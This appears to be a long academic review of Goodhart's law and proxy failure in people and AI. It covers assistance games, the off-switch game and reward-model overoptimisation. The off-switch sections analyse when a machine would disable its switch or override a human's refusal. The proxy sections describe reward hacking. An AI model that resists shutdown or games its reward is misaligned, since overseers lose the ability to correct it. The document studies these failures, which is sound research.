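The magazine's editors designed the ranking, but they did not assign it to any applicant as a goal. An applicant who adopts it has set her own goal, so she cannot blame a designer, as the CoinRun agent's defenders could. Nguyen doubts that a better metric would solve her problem, because large institutions need measures that people with little shared background can apply in the same way everywhere. He takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides, a hide being enough land to support an average family. A hide was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only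 local people could judge its size. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can administer it, but he cannot tell from the acreage how many people the land will feed. The uniformity that makes a metric useful to an institution also makes it a poor fit for one person's life. Neth's model shows what people can lose by maximising a metric that omits some of their values, and Nguyen gives a reason to expect institutional metrics to omit them.

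People adopt such metrics anyway, partly because clear goals are pleasant. As in a game, they know what to aim for and how well they are doing. They can also justify themselves easily to others who use the same scale. Nguyen thinks the benefits of a common target can outweigh the loss of detail when the aim is to cut carbon emissions or raise vaccination rates, but he is more doubtful about a common standard for fitness, music or family life.

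### Mistaking a means for an end

A high rank may help an applicant gain influence or a good job, and the applicant may also want it a little for its own sake. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct an example in which even a slight confusion of means and ends leads to the worst possible result.

A machine moves between three states. In the common state it gets no reward, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, ε. A successful attempt takes it to the instrumental goal, where it loses 1 per step. It can stay there or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward, M, and then returns it to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

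Suppose ε is 0.01 and M is 20. If the machine always tries to move on, a full round takes an average of 100 steps in the common state and one step in each of the other two. The machine earns 20 − 1 = 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. This is the best possible average. The worst is −1 per step, which the machine gets by staying at the instrumental goal forever.

The value of a state also includes the rewards it leads to. Relative to the common state, the instrumental goal has a value of about 18.6, because a machine that is already there avoids about 100 steps of waiting, each worth 0.186 on average. Marklund and colleagues define a confused proxy as a mixture of reward and value,

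proxy = (1 − β) × reward + β × value,

where β is the degree of confusion. The table uses a β of 0.1.

| State | True reward | Value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 18.6 | 0.96 |
| Terminal goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.98 |

The proxy reward for the terminal goal is almost correct, and it is about twenty times the proxy reward for the instrumental goal. But the machine can get 0.96 per step by staying at the instrumental goal, while completing full rounds yields an average of only (0.96 + 19.98)/102, or about 0.21 per step. A machine that maximises the proxy will therefore stay at the instrumental goal and receive a true reward of −1 per step.

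With these numbers, the failure begins when β passes about 0.06. At 0.05, the proxy for the instrumental goal is slightly negative and the machine completes its rounds. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum degree of confusion, however small, the worst outcome follows if M is large enough and ε small enough. This is possible in the example because the machine cannot return often to the high-reward state, and it can remain as long as it likes in a state that is useful only as a step towards it.

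The failure passes both the goal test and the procedure test. The machine would complete its rounds if it maximised the true reward, or if it pursued the proxy less single-mindedly. For example, if it left the instrumental goal with a probability of one in ten at each step, it would spend ten steps there on average. It would then earn (20 − 10)/111, or about 0.09 per step, which is half the best possible average and far better than −1.

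AI developers can introduce this confusion when they use an algorithm to infer a reward from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues consider an algorithm that observes people choosing between single steps from the same starting point. The people judge each step by the value of the state it leads to, but the algorithm assumes that they consider only immediate reward. With unlimited data, it learns the value function instead of the reward, so β is 1. In the three-state example with ε at 0.01, the machine ends with the worst average whenever M is above about 1.01.

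In an earlier experiment that they cite, an agent learned to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward inferred in a similar way. It had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Finishing the level would have ended the game and any further reward. Their theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of confusion to be too strict for real cases. Researchers have also known since 1999 how to add rewards for intermediate steps without changing which behaviour is best overall.

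The human parallel is a student who keeps collecting credentials and never begins the work she wanted them for. She has confused a means with her goal, but some people confuse evidence of their goal with the goal itself. An academic who pursues citations for their own sake makes this second mistake, because citations are more a sign that a paper is good than a means of making it good.

### Reasoning about what one wants

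Someone who reasons only about the means to a fixed end cannot discover that the end is a poor version of what she cared about, because she judges everything she learns by whether it helps her reach that end. Nguyen writes that he began rock climbing with the usual aim of managing ever more difficult climbs, and that it made him miserable. A climber who considered only means would have treated the misery as an obstacle and looked for a better training plan. Nguyen instead changed his aim to finding elegant climbs and doing them with as much control as he could, and his trips then left him restored and happy.

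The philosopher Elijah Millgram calls this kind of learning practical induction. People try out a specific aim, live with it for a while, and use their interest or boredom as evidence of whether it suits them. On this account, people can use reason to correct their aims as well as to achieve them.

Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson defend a related view, that practical reasoning includes working out what one's ends consist of. A person who wants a good education cannot look for the means to it until she has some idea of what would count as one. She might think of it as gaining useful knowledge or as following her curiosity. Each of these is a version of the end itself, whereas a scholarship might be a means to it. Richardson holds that people can reason about such versions by asking how well each fits with their other ends. If this view is right, an applicant who adopts the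 ranking as her goal has skipped this part of reasoning, and greater skill at getting into highly ranked schools will not make up for it.

### The Humean reply

David Hume held that reason alone cannot give anyone an end, and philosophers who follow him can explain these cases without special reasoning about ends. The unhappy climber also wanted to enjoy himself, and pursuing his first aim kept him from doing so. Nguyen tells of a couple on holiday in Europe who refused to go to the opera and cancelled dinners with friends because they had not met their daily step goals. They had presumably also come for the sights and the company. If pursuing the step goals lost them more of what they wanted than it gained, it was already instrumentally irrational. Humeans can likewise treat choosing between versions of a good education as finding the one that best serves the person's other desires.

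Adopting a metric is an act, so a person can assess it by the ends she already has. Suppose an applicant would choose a school worth 9 by her present values if she thought carefully, and the highest-ranked school that would admit her is worth 6. If the time and worry of deciding carefully reduce the value of that option by 2, she does better to think, by 7 to 6. If they reduce it by 4, she does better to follow the ranking, by 6 to 5. Even then, she has a reason only to use the ranking for this decision. If she comes to care about rank for its own sake, that will affect her later choices too, and the calculation has to include them.

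Nguyen's main argument fits this reply quite well. He says that control over the details of one's values is "instrumentally good", because people who adjust their values to their own circumstances tend to live better. He is undecided whether losing that control is also bad in itself.

The reply works only while the person has other ends. Suppose the applicant's capture becomes complete and rank is the only thing she wants from her education. If the school she would once have chosen ranks 40th and the alternative ranks 5th, it is now instrumentally rational for her to choose the alternative and not spend time reconsidering. A Humean can say that adopting the ranking was a mistake, judged by what she wanted then, but not that she is making a mistake now. An applicant who adopted the ranking before she had formed any other aims didn't even make the earlier mistake. The goal test doesn't clearly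 apply to her either, because the proxy is now what she intends.

Most people who adopt a measure as their goal still have other ends that pursuing it could frustrate, since almost everyone dislikes being bored, tired and lonely. A machine that maximises one fixed reward has no other ends from the start.

Practical induction does not fully solve the problem of complete capture. Nguyen admits that a captured person can be energetic, motivated and wholehearted, like a businessman who cares only about money. If clear goals are as pleasant as Nguyen says, such a person may get encouraging feedback for years. Interest and boredom are only signs of whether an aim suits someone, and a well-designed score could keep a person interested without benefiting them. Those who think the contented businessman is still making a mistake need a standard other than his desires and feelings, and Humeans deny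 that reason can supply one.

### Proxy failure as an inherent risk

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that the same kind of failure threatens every system that pursues a goal, whether or not anyone in it reasons. Their first example is Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid first for dead rats and then for rats' tails. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but people soon saw live rats without tails, and some residents were breeding rats for the bounty. When the scheme ended, the breeders released their rats and the population surged.

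In their model, a regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for it. In Hanoi, the regulator was the colonial government, the agents were the rat catchers, and the proxy was the number of tails. The regulator can also be a peahen choosing a mate by his tail, or the part of a person's brain that sets priorities among habits, with dopamine signals as a proxy for value. A drug that raises dopamine directly strengthens the habit of taking it, although no part of the brain intends to cheat.

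Regulators almost always use proxies, because they cannot observe most goals directly or predict every consequence of an action. John and colleagues add that a regulator must choose between options, and that choosing consistently requires ranking them on a single scale. This reason is weaker than the other two, because the single scale might match the regulator's goal exactly.

A pressure towards failure arises when agents gain or lose according to the proxy and the system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy that do not serve the goal. These ways are often easier, so agents tend to find them, by calculation or by trial and error. John and colleagues do not claim that the proxy must fail. If a sales department rewards its staff for the number of calls they make, and this leads to many short calls and few sales, the company may go bankrupt, and that risk gives managers a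 reason to correct the measure. They also acknowledge that nobody has rigorously tested the supposed link between complexity and failure, and that it is unclear what a single formal model of all these cases would look like. "Inherent risk" is therefore a reasonable description of the pressure, but not a measure of how often or how badly proxies fail.

The journal published the paper with twenty commentaries, and several of them disputed how it assigns goals. Nonacs argued that a peahen's true goal is to have offspring that will attract mates, so choosing a beautiful male is not a failure. Pernu objected to describing natural systems in terms of goals and agents, and preferred the language of control theory. He also pointed out that addiction is a success when judged by the dopamine system's goal, and proposed judging each case by the goal of the larger system that contains it. Bartlett thought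 the paper relied too heavily on selection and gave too little weight to goal-directed behaviour in evolution. Other commentators said that human goals are hard to define, especially those of a whole society.

John and colleagues reply that a proxy fails only relative to a particular choice of regulator, goal and agent, and that no single choice is correct. They reject Pernu's preference for the larger system because a market can raise profits by getting people addicted, and those people's goals should arguably come first. Similarly, the law school ranking can serve a magazine that wants a list people will read while failing an applicant who wanted a legal education that suited her.

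This reply leaves open which goal should count when one person's goals conflict. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that addicts' behaviour reflects their preferences because they choose to take the drug. John and colleagues object that this view assumes the failure cannot happen. A Humean who wants to criticise a captured applicant must also reject Becker and Murphy's view, because if the applicant's choices alone defined her ends, no metric she pursued could defeat them.

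## Keeping the maximiser and making it unsure of its goal

People who blame Goodhart failures on the goal can accept that nobody will ever write down the right goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes to keep the maximising machine but stop writing its goal. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out his proposal as three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it is uncertain at first what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

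Under this design, the machine treats an instruction as evidence of what someone wants, not as a goal to maximise. If King Midas asks for everything he touches to turn to gold, the machine learns that he wants a lot of gold. If it has also learned that people who ask for gold usually want to go on eating, it will leave his food alone. Russell is in effect trying to put the goal test into practice. The machine's objective is the intended goal, described as "whatever this person wants", so nobody has to list what the goal contains.

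### Assistance games

The formal version of the proposal is called an assistance game. A human and a machine receive the same reward, which depends on the human's preferences, θ. The human knows θ and acts first. The machine sees her action but not θ, and then acts in turn. If π_H is the human's rule for choosing an action and π_A is the machine's rule for responding to it, both receive

r(π_H(θ), π_A(π_H(θ)); θ).

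The human's action affects the reward and also gives the machine evidence about θ. Suppose Alice takes out some flour, and the machine infers that she wants to bake either bread or a cake. It can heat the oven, which helps in both cases, and wait to see what she takes out next.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) credits two research groups with introducing these games independently, in 2014 and 2016. It also describes AssistanceZero, a 2025 method that gave effective help in the building game Minecraft when the user could have any of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies the theory of repeated games. It lets the human's preferences change from round to round, but assumes the whole sequence is settled before play begins. That assumption leaves out machines that change what people want, as a recommendation system can.

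### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal often has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues asked whether uncertainty about the goal would remove that reason. In their model, a machine considering an action can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or defer to a human. If it defers, it tells her what it intends to do, and she either allows the action or switches the machine off.

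Suppose the machine assigns probability 0.7 to the action being worth 5 to the human and 0.3 to it being worth −8. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 8 = 1.1 on average. If the machine defers and the human judges correctly, she will allow the action when it is worth 5 and switch the machine off when it is worth −8. Deferring is therefore worth 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 on average. The machine does better by leaving the off switch alone, because the human will use it only when the action would have harmed her.

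Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the other two options, for any belief the machine has about the action's value. Deferring is strictly better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the action being good and some to it being bad.

People make mistakes, however. If the human errs with probability e in either direction, deferring is worth

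0.7 × (1 − e) × 5 − 0.3 × e × 8 = 3.5 − 5.9e.

This is more than 1.1 only when e is below about 0.41. A machine that is more confident the action is good will tolerate fewer mistakes.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Highest error rate at which the machine defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.1 | 3.5 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 15% |
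| 0.99 | 4.87 | 4.95 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0% |

A machine that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by deferring, because the human can only agree with it or make a mistake. A machine that maximises a fixed proxy has even less reason to defer. Suppose its goal is clicks, the action will certainly bring 5 of them, and the human will allow the action with probability 0.7. Acting brings 5 clicks and deferring brings 3.5 on average. The human's refusal might show that the action is bad for her, but it would not change how many clicks the action would bring.

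The machine's reason to defer comes from uncertainty about what the action is worth. Even a machine that knew Alice's preferences perfectly might lack some fact that she knows, and it would then have the same reason to defer. But *The Oversight Game* cites a 2025 result that private information can lead even a machine with the right goal to resist shutdown. If the machine knows something that Alice does not, it may expect her to decide wrongly.

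Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a more realistic kind of human error, in which mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. The human allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the base of natural logarithms and a higher β means worse judgement. With β at 2, she would wrongly stop the good action in the example 7.6% of the time and wrongly allow the bad one 1.8% of the time. Deferring would then be worth 3.19. If the machine's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

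Δ = σ²s − |μ|c.

Here s is the average rate at which the human's chance of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and c is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is very uncertain and her decisions depend strongly on the action's value. The second term is the loss the machine would expect if she overruled it at random.

The design does not make machines defer to everybody. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, and say that it would be irresponsible to show the child an off switch. Designers also can't make a machine safe by giving it as much uncertainty as possible. In simulations where the machine gets a noisy signal of what a customer wants, it is most useful when its uncertainty matches how noisy the signal really is. With more uncertainty it defers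 more readily but brings the customer less value, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. Some uncertainty is still necessary. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a machine that has to estimate a human's utilities from what she communicates, and finds that a machine with no uncertainty will disable its switch if the human is imperfectly rational.

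The model also assumes that the machine can learn about the action's value only from the human's decision. Suppose the machine in the example could disable its switch, find out for itself whether the action was good, and then decide. That would be worth 3.5, while deferring to a human who sometimes errs is worth 3.5 − 5.9e. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is an important limitation.

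### Why a machine might not defer

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), Neth argues that the theorem depends on strong assumptions about how the machine reasons and what it can learn. He uses an example of Russell's, in which an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking is worth 10 on average. Deferring to Alice is worth 18, because she will approve 60% of the time and the booking will then be worth 30 on average.

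Now suppose Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90. Booking is worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob gains only 0.5 by deferring. A small chance that he mishears Alice, or that she is lying or deceiving herself about what she wants, is enough to cancel this gain. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, deferring is worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is less than 40 once ε is above about 1.2%. With his earlier, less confident belief, Rob would defer until ε reached about 31%.

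Rob can hear Alice's answer and still ignore it. If ε is 2% and she says no, Rob will calculate that the booking is still worth about 2.8 to her on average. She probably means it, but she would lose far more from a mistaken refusal than from an unwanted booking. If Rob is free to choose after hearing her answer, he will book the hotel anyway. The theorem about deferring does not follow from the value of information alone, because a machine that defers also gives up the option of overruling the answer.

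One could reply that Rob is right to ignore Alice, because if his beliefs are sound, she does better on average when he books. Neth accepts this, but answers that the outcome then depends on Rob's prior beliefs about her preferences. Machines were meant to be uncertain because nobody could write down the correct reward function, and the correct prior is presumably just as hard to write down. Russell imagines a machine whose plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine were confident enough that people would accept this, it might carry out the plan without asking.

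The goal test cannot detect this fault, because Rob's objective is already Alice's utility. If he serves her badly, the error is in his beliefs about what she wants, just as the Chancellor's error was in his beliefs about £M3. The goal in Russell's design is correct by definition, but the designers can still misspecify the prior.

Neth also questions whether the machine would want to learn about people's preferences. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes an expected utility maximiser expect to do worse. His proof assumes that the agent is certain to update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. But no known method can do exact updating quickly in every case, and an advanced machine would probably realise that its updating could go wrong. Neth says that any chance of this, however small, creates some situation in which maximising expected utility requires the machine to refuse free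 information. Good's theorem also fails for some decision rules that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, since evidence can mislead. Designers may want machines to follow such rules because many people are averse to risk themselves.

These objections show that deference is not guaranteed, though Neth accepts that a machine might still almost always defer. He replies that one failure could be irreversible and that people often send misleading signals about their preferences. His 1.2% threshold comes from an example in which Rob is already 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel and would lose little by being wrong. In the earlier example, where the action could lose 8, a machine that was 90% sure would still defer at error rates up to 15%. How often a real machine would refuse to defer depends on its confidence and on what is at stake, and no general figure is available for either.

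### When it is right to pursue the likelier goal

A machine that defers to people might still harm them by the way it maximises under uncertainty. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued that the right kind of uncertainty prevents this. If people properly account for all their uncertainty about the goal, he writes in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all".

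His example is a robot that must cross a floor to reach a flag and loses 1 for every turn it takes. If its designers add a penalty of 100 for running over a baby, it steers round the baby and smashes some vases. They could add a penalty for vases too, but would probably forget something else. Armstrong would have the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people value. Suppose it learns from other examples that people value about one object in six, each a tenth as much as the baby. A nine-turn route over two unknown objects then has an expected loss of 9 + 2 × 10/6, or about 12.3, and the robot prefers it to a more direct route over more unknown objects.

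People may also underestimate how many things they value. They might first say they care about one object in twelve, then correct this to one in nine and later to one in six, when the true figure is one in three. Armstrong suggests that the robot could learn from this pattern of corrections and move straight to one in three. It would then choose a route that crosses only one unknown object.

But uncertainty does not always make a maximiser cautious. In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong describes a robot that can move between a left and a right square. It assigns a 50.1% probability to the goal of spending time in the left square and 49.9% to the goal of spending time in the right one. Each turn in the correct square is worth 1. The robot does best to go left and stay there, for an average of 0.501 per turn. If it divided its time equally, it would average less than 0.5, because it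 would waste some turns crossing.

Even someone who wants the robot in the right-hand square would choose this policy if she did not know in advance which goal it would find more likely. An even chance of getting every turn is better than the certainty of getting slightly under half of them. After learning the probabilities, she would wish the robot had gone right. A tiny difference in probability would have left her goal with nothing, which looks like a Goodhart failure, but the policy was still the best one to choose beforehand.

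The example assumes the robot can never learn which goal is correct, as a summary Rohin Shah shared in the comments makes clear. If the robot could ask, it would have a strong reason to, because it would then get almost 1 per turn instead of 0.501.

Armstrong's result also requires every turn in a square to be worth as much as the one before. Suppose instead that the robot has 100 hours to divide between the squares, and that x hours in the correct square are worth √x. It should then choose x, the hours on the left, to maximise

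0.501√x + 0.499√(100 − x).

The maximum is at about 50.2 hours on the left and 49.8 on the right. Under this curve, the second goal loses less than half an hour for being slightly less likely, where before it lost everything. If the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, the less likely goal would still get about 1.2 hours, enough for 11% of the most it could have. Armstrong uses milder diminishing returns and finds that a robot that gives less weight to later rewards keeps returning to both squares forever.

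He thinks that people fear Goodhart failures partly because their values have this shape. They do not regard a world with twice as much friendship and no fun as equal to a world with the usual amount of both. If designers know this, they can build it into the candidate goals, and the machine will have a reason to balance those goals.

The robot's choice also depends on which options are available. In another of Armstrong's examples, it can choose a square worth 0.7 per turn if the first goal is correct and 0.5 if the second is. The average is 0.60, so the robot prefers this square to either extreme. But if another square is worth 1.5 under the first goal and −0.1 under the second, the robot will choose that one because its average is 0.70, even though there is almost an even chance that it is doing harm.

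### Demski's objections

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, replied to Armstrong in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) and withdrew his earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional variant.

Demski's first objection is that a mixture of imperfect goals is itself an imperfect goal. If the machine gives probabilities w₁, w₂, … to the utility functions u₁, u₂, …, it maximises w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + …, which is a single function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the related point that a machine that can learn nothing more about its reward behaves exactly as it would if it were certain of the average. So if imperfect functions become dangerous under strong optimisation, Demski sees no reason why an average of them should be safe.

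Such a mixture can also sacrifice the correct goal. The table gives an example with three candidate goals and two plans.

| Candidate goal | Probability | Value of plan A | Value of plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct one | 0.4 | 6 | 0 |
| A wrong one | 0.3 | 6 | 12 |
| Another wrong one | 0.3 | 6 | 12 |
| Average | | 6 | 7.2 |

The machine chooses plan B, which is worth nothing by the correct goal, even though it assigns that goal the highest probability of the three. Demski roughly estimates that the correct goal needs a probability above one half to guarantee that it has any effect on the choice. He adds that real cases should be less extreme, because the candidate goals are all plausible interpretations of the same evidence and should agree about many plans.

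Demski also doubts that the correct goal will be among the candidates. Bayesian methods often guarantee good results only if at least one hypothesis is true, an assumption called realizability. The world is far more complicated than any set of hypotheses a machine inside it can represent, and people may not have an exact utility function. If no candidate is correct, the machine's beliefs may never settle, however much evidence it collects.

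The estimates may be badly calibrated too. Demski requires that no systematic correction could improve them. If plans that a machine valued at 9 have turned out to be worth 5 on average, it should lower its next estimate of 9. Bayesian shrinkage makes the right correction only if the prior is right, and updating on evidence does not guarantee that the machine will notice a persistent bias. Methods that learn from past errors can fix this for common cases, but they give less protection against extreme values that the machine has rarely encountered, which strong optimisation tends to lead to.

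### Armstrong's replies

Armstrong agreed that the correct goal must be among the candidates. In his research, he defined a person's preferences as whatever a specified process constructs from observations, so the correct goal is included by definition. This answers the objection only for those who accept that the process produces what they want. Demski replied that he would rather develop methods that do not need a complete set of candidates, partly because people do not exactly have a utility function.

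On the sacrifice of the correct goal, Armstrong replied that the threshold of one half applies only if true utility is roughly proportional to resources. Many people think that losing any one of several important things would be a disaster. Suppose plan B destroys something vital, so that it is worth −20 under the correct goal instead of 0. Plan B's average value then falls to −0.8, and the machine chooses plan A. It does so because the loss is large compared with what plan B gains under the other goals. If plan B were worth 30 under each of the wrong goals, its average would be 10 and the machine would choose it. Demski agreed that some further assumption was needed, but preferred an assumption about how much the candidate goals agree with each other, rather than one about resources.

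Armstrong concluded that they both thought extra information could reduce Goodhart failures, but that it was unclear whether it could eliminate them. This is more modest than his original claim.

*All I know is Goodhart* considers what a machine could do if it knew only that Goodhart failures occur. Suppose one plan scores 10 on the proxy and another scores 8, and each score is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. The errors cancel on average, so the expected values are still 10 and 8. The machine therefore maximises the proxy as before, and this kind of uncertainty gives no protection.

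But people usually know more than this. They expect maximising the proxy without limit to be worse than leaving things as they are. A factory that maximises the number of straight pieces of metal will probably make hardly any usable nails. If the machine knows this, errors in the two directions are no longer equally likely, and it will no longer simply maximise the proxy. A commenter objected that the machine could find a different plan that scored almost as well on the proxy and failed in some other way. Knowing that one plan is bad helps little unless the machine also knows which other plans share its fault.

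As with noisy estimates, maximising expected utility would be best if the machine had ideal beliefs about every possible error. But nobody knows how to specify such beliefs, so a real machine would have to use an approximation, which is another proxy. A better approximation should still reduce the damage, since it leaves a smaller gap for the machine to exploit.

Wei Dai, commenting on Armstrong's 2019 post, asked what would happen once the machine had learned all it could. Armstrong answered that some uncertainty would always remain, and that people might accept the resulting losses to avoid maximising the wrong thing. Wei Dai replied that the machine could waste enormous resources on values that people do not have. It might also obstruct people who were still working out their own values, because they might later want to change its goal or switch it off. The off-switch game supports this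 worry, because the machine gains nothing by deferring to the human if nothing she does could change its estimate. Wei Dai concluded that keeping the machine safe would depend mostly on having a reliable way to switch it off.

Demski thinks uncertainty about the goal should also limit how hard a machine optimises. He was attracted to quantilizers, which choose at random from the better options instead of always taking the best, because they can safely optimise harder as they become more certain of the goal. He thinks a machine that represents its uncertainty accurately is justified in optimising harder than one that ignores it, but never without limit.

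## Limiting how hard a system optimises

A machine that is uncertain about its goal is cautious only when its beliefs favour caution, and those beliefs may be wrong. Designers can instead limit how far a system raises its measure, whatever it believes. This approach suits people who blame Goodhart failures on the optimisation procedure, because it keeps the flawed measure and tries to use it only as far as it helps.

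### Overoptimising a reward model

Companies often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they will prefer, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measures how far a developer can raise the reward model's scores before the answers get worse.

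Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the study used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, which served as proxies. The study then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against each proxy in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself.

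They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the model's behaviour has moved from its starting point. If the original model gives answer y with probability π₀(y) and the optimised one gives it with probability π(y), then

KL = Σ π(y) × log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where the sum runs over all answers and the logarithm is natural. A model that starts by giving two answers equally often and ends by always giving the same one has moved by log 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 0.6 for n = 4 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

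In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each method, in which d is the square root of the KL divergence and the constants α and β depend on the reward model. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the position of its peak.

| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
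| Gain is highest at | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Highest gain | α²/(4β) | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| Gain returns to zero at | Twice the d of the peak | About 2.7 times the d of the peak |

If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.15 for reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at about 1.55 when d is 10.3. These constants are invented, but they reflect the finding that reinforcement learning needs much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. A limit on KL divergence that suits one method may therefore be wrong for the other.

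Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data with n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results for n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a lower β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

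Developers often keep the chatbot close to its starting point by subtracting a KL divergence penalty from the reward. In these experiments, the penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

The failure passes both the goal test and the procedure test. Optimising the gold score directly would remove it by definition, and stopping at the peak gives a higher gold score than continuing. But nobody can find the peak without gold scores, which a real developer has to get from people. Gao and colleagues think the extremal variant mainly explains the downturn, because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. A proxy might learn to reward longer answers and keep doing so after extra length stops helping.

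Gao and colleagues also calculated the benefit of pausing to collect fresh comparisons and train a new reward model. If a developer splits a run into k equal stages, and each stage follows the fitted curve from its beginning, the final gain rises by β × d × log k. With the constants above, a single run of reinforcement learning to d = 5 gains 1.29, and four stages gain 2.33. This method corrects the reward model during optimisation instead of limiting how far the system optimises. They had not tested it, and they expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short.

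### How the limit depends on the data

Some newer methods train a chatbot directly on human comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences. Correcting one known flaw in the objective, related to answer length, did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

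Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the limit on KL should depend on the number of comparisons, M. In their mathematical model, the true values of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to any one question. They prove that the average gain over the starting model can never exceed

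σ√(2 × min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

With p at 0.01 and 300,000 comparisons, the second term in the brackets is about 8.7. Allowing a KL divergence above 8.7 therefore cannot raise this ceiling, and gives the system more room to exploit errors in the proxy. Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising the limit on KL divergence by only about 2.3.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold score, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. But a curve in log M explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy hardly distinguish the predicted law from a similar one. The experiment does show that extra data brings rapidly diminishing returns. It selected or reweighted answers that a model had already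 written, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and full training for later work.

### Early stopping

To see why the true reward rises and then falls, suppose an agent has ten hours to divide between two tasks and starts with none assigned. With x hours on the first task and y on the second, the true reward is x + 2y, but the proxy is 2x + y. The quickest way to raise the proxy is to add two hours to the first task for every hour added to the second, which also raises the true reward. The ten hours run out at x = 6.67 and y = 3.33, where the true reward is 13.3. The agent can then raise the proxy only by moving hours from the second task to the first. It ends with all ten hours on the first task, and the true reward falls to 10.

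*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains Goodhart failures in small simulated worlds geometrically. It represents each possible behaviour by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. These behaviours form a shape with flat sides, and every reward is a direction in the same space. Optimisation moves in the direction of the proxy reward until it reaches a side, then turns and continues along it. Each turn can take it away from the true reward. The angle between the proxy and true rewards measures how different they are, and is about 37° in the example.

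Researchers ran experiments in many randomly generated worlds, with proxies that differed from the true reward by various amounts. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the system optimised the proxy harder. A flawed proxy is therefore often safe to maximise in these worlds, although that percentage depends on how the researchers drew the rewards.

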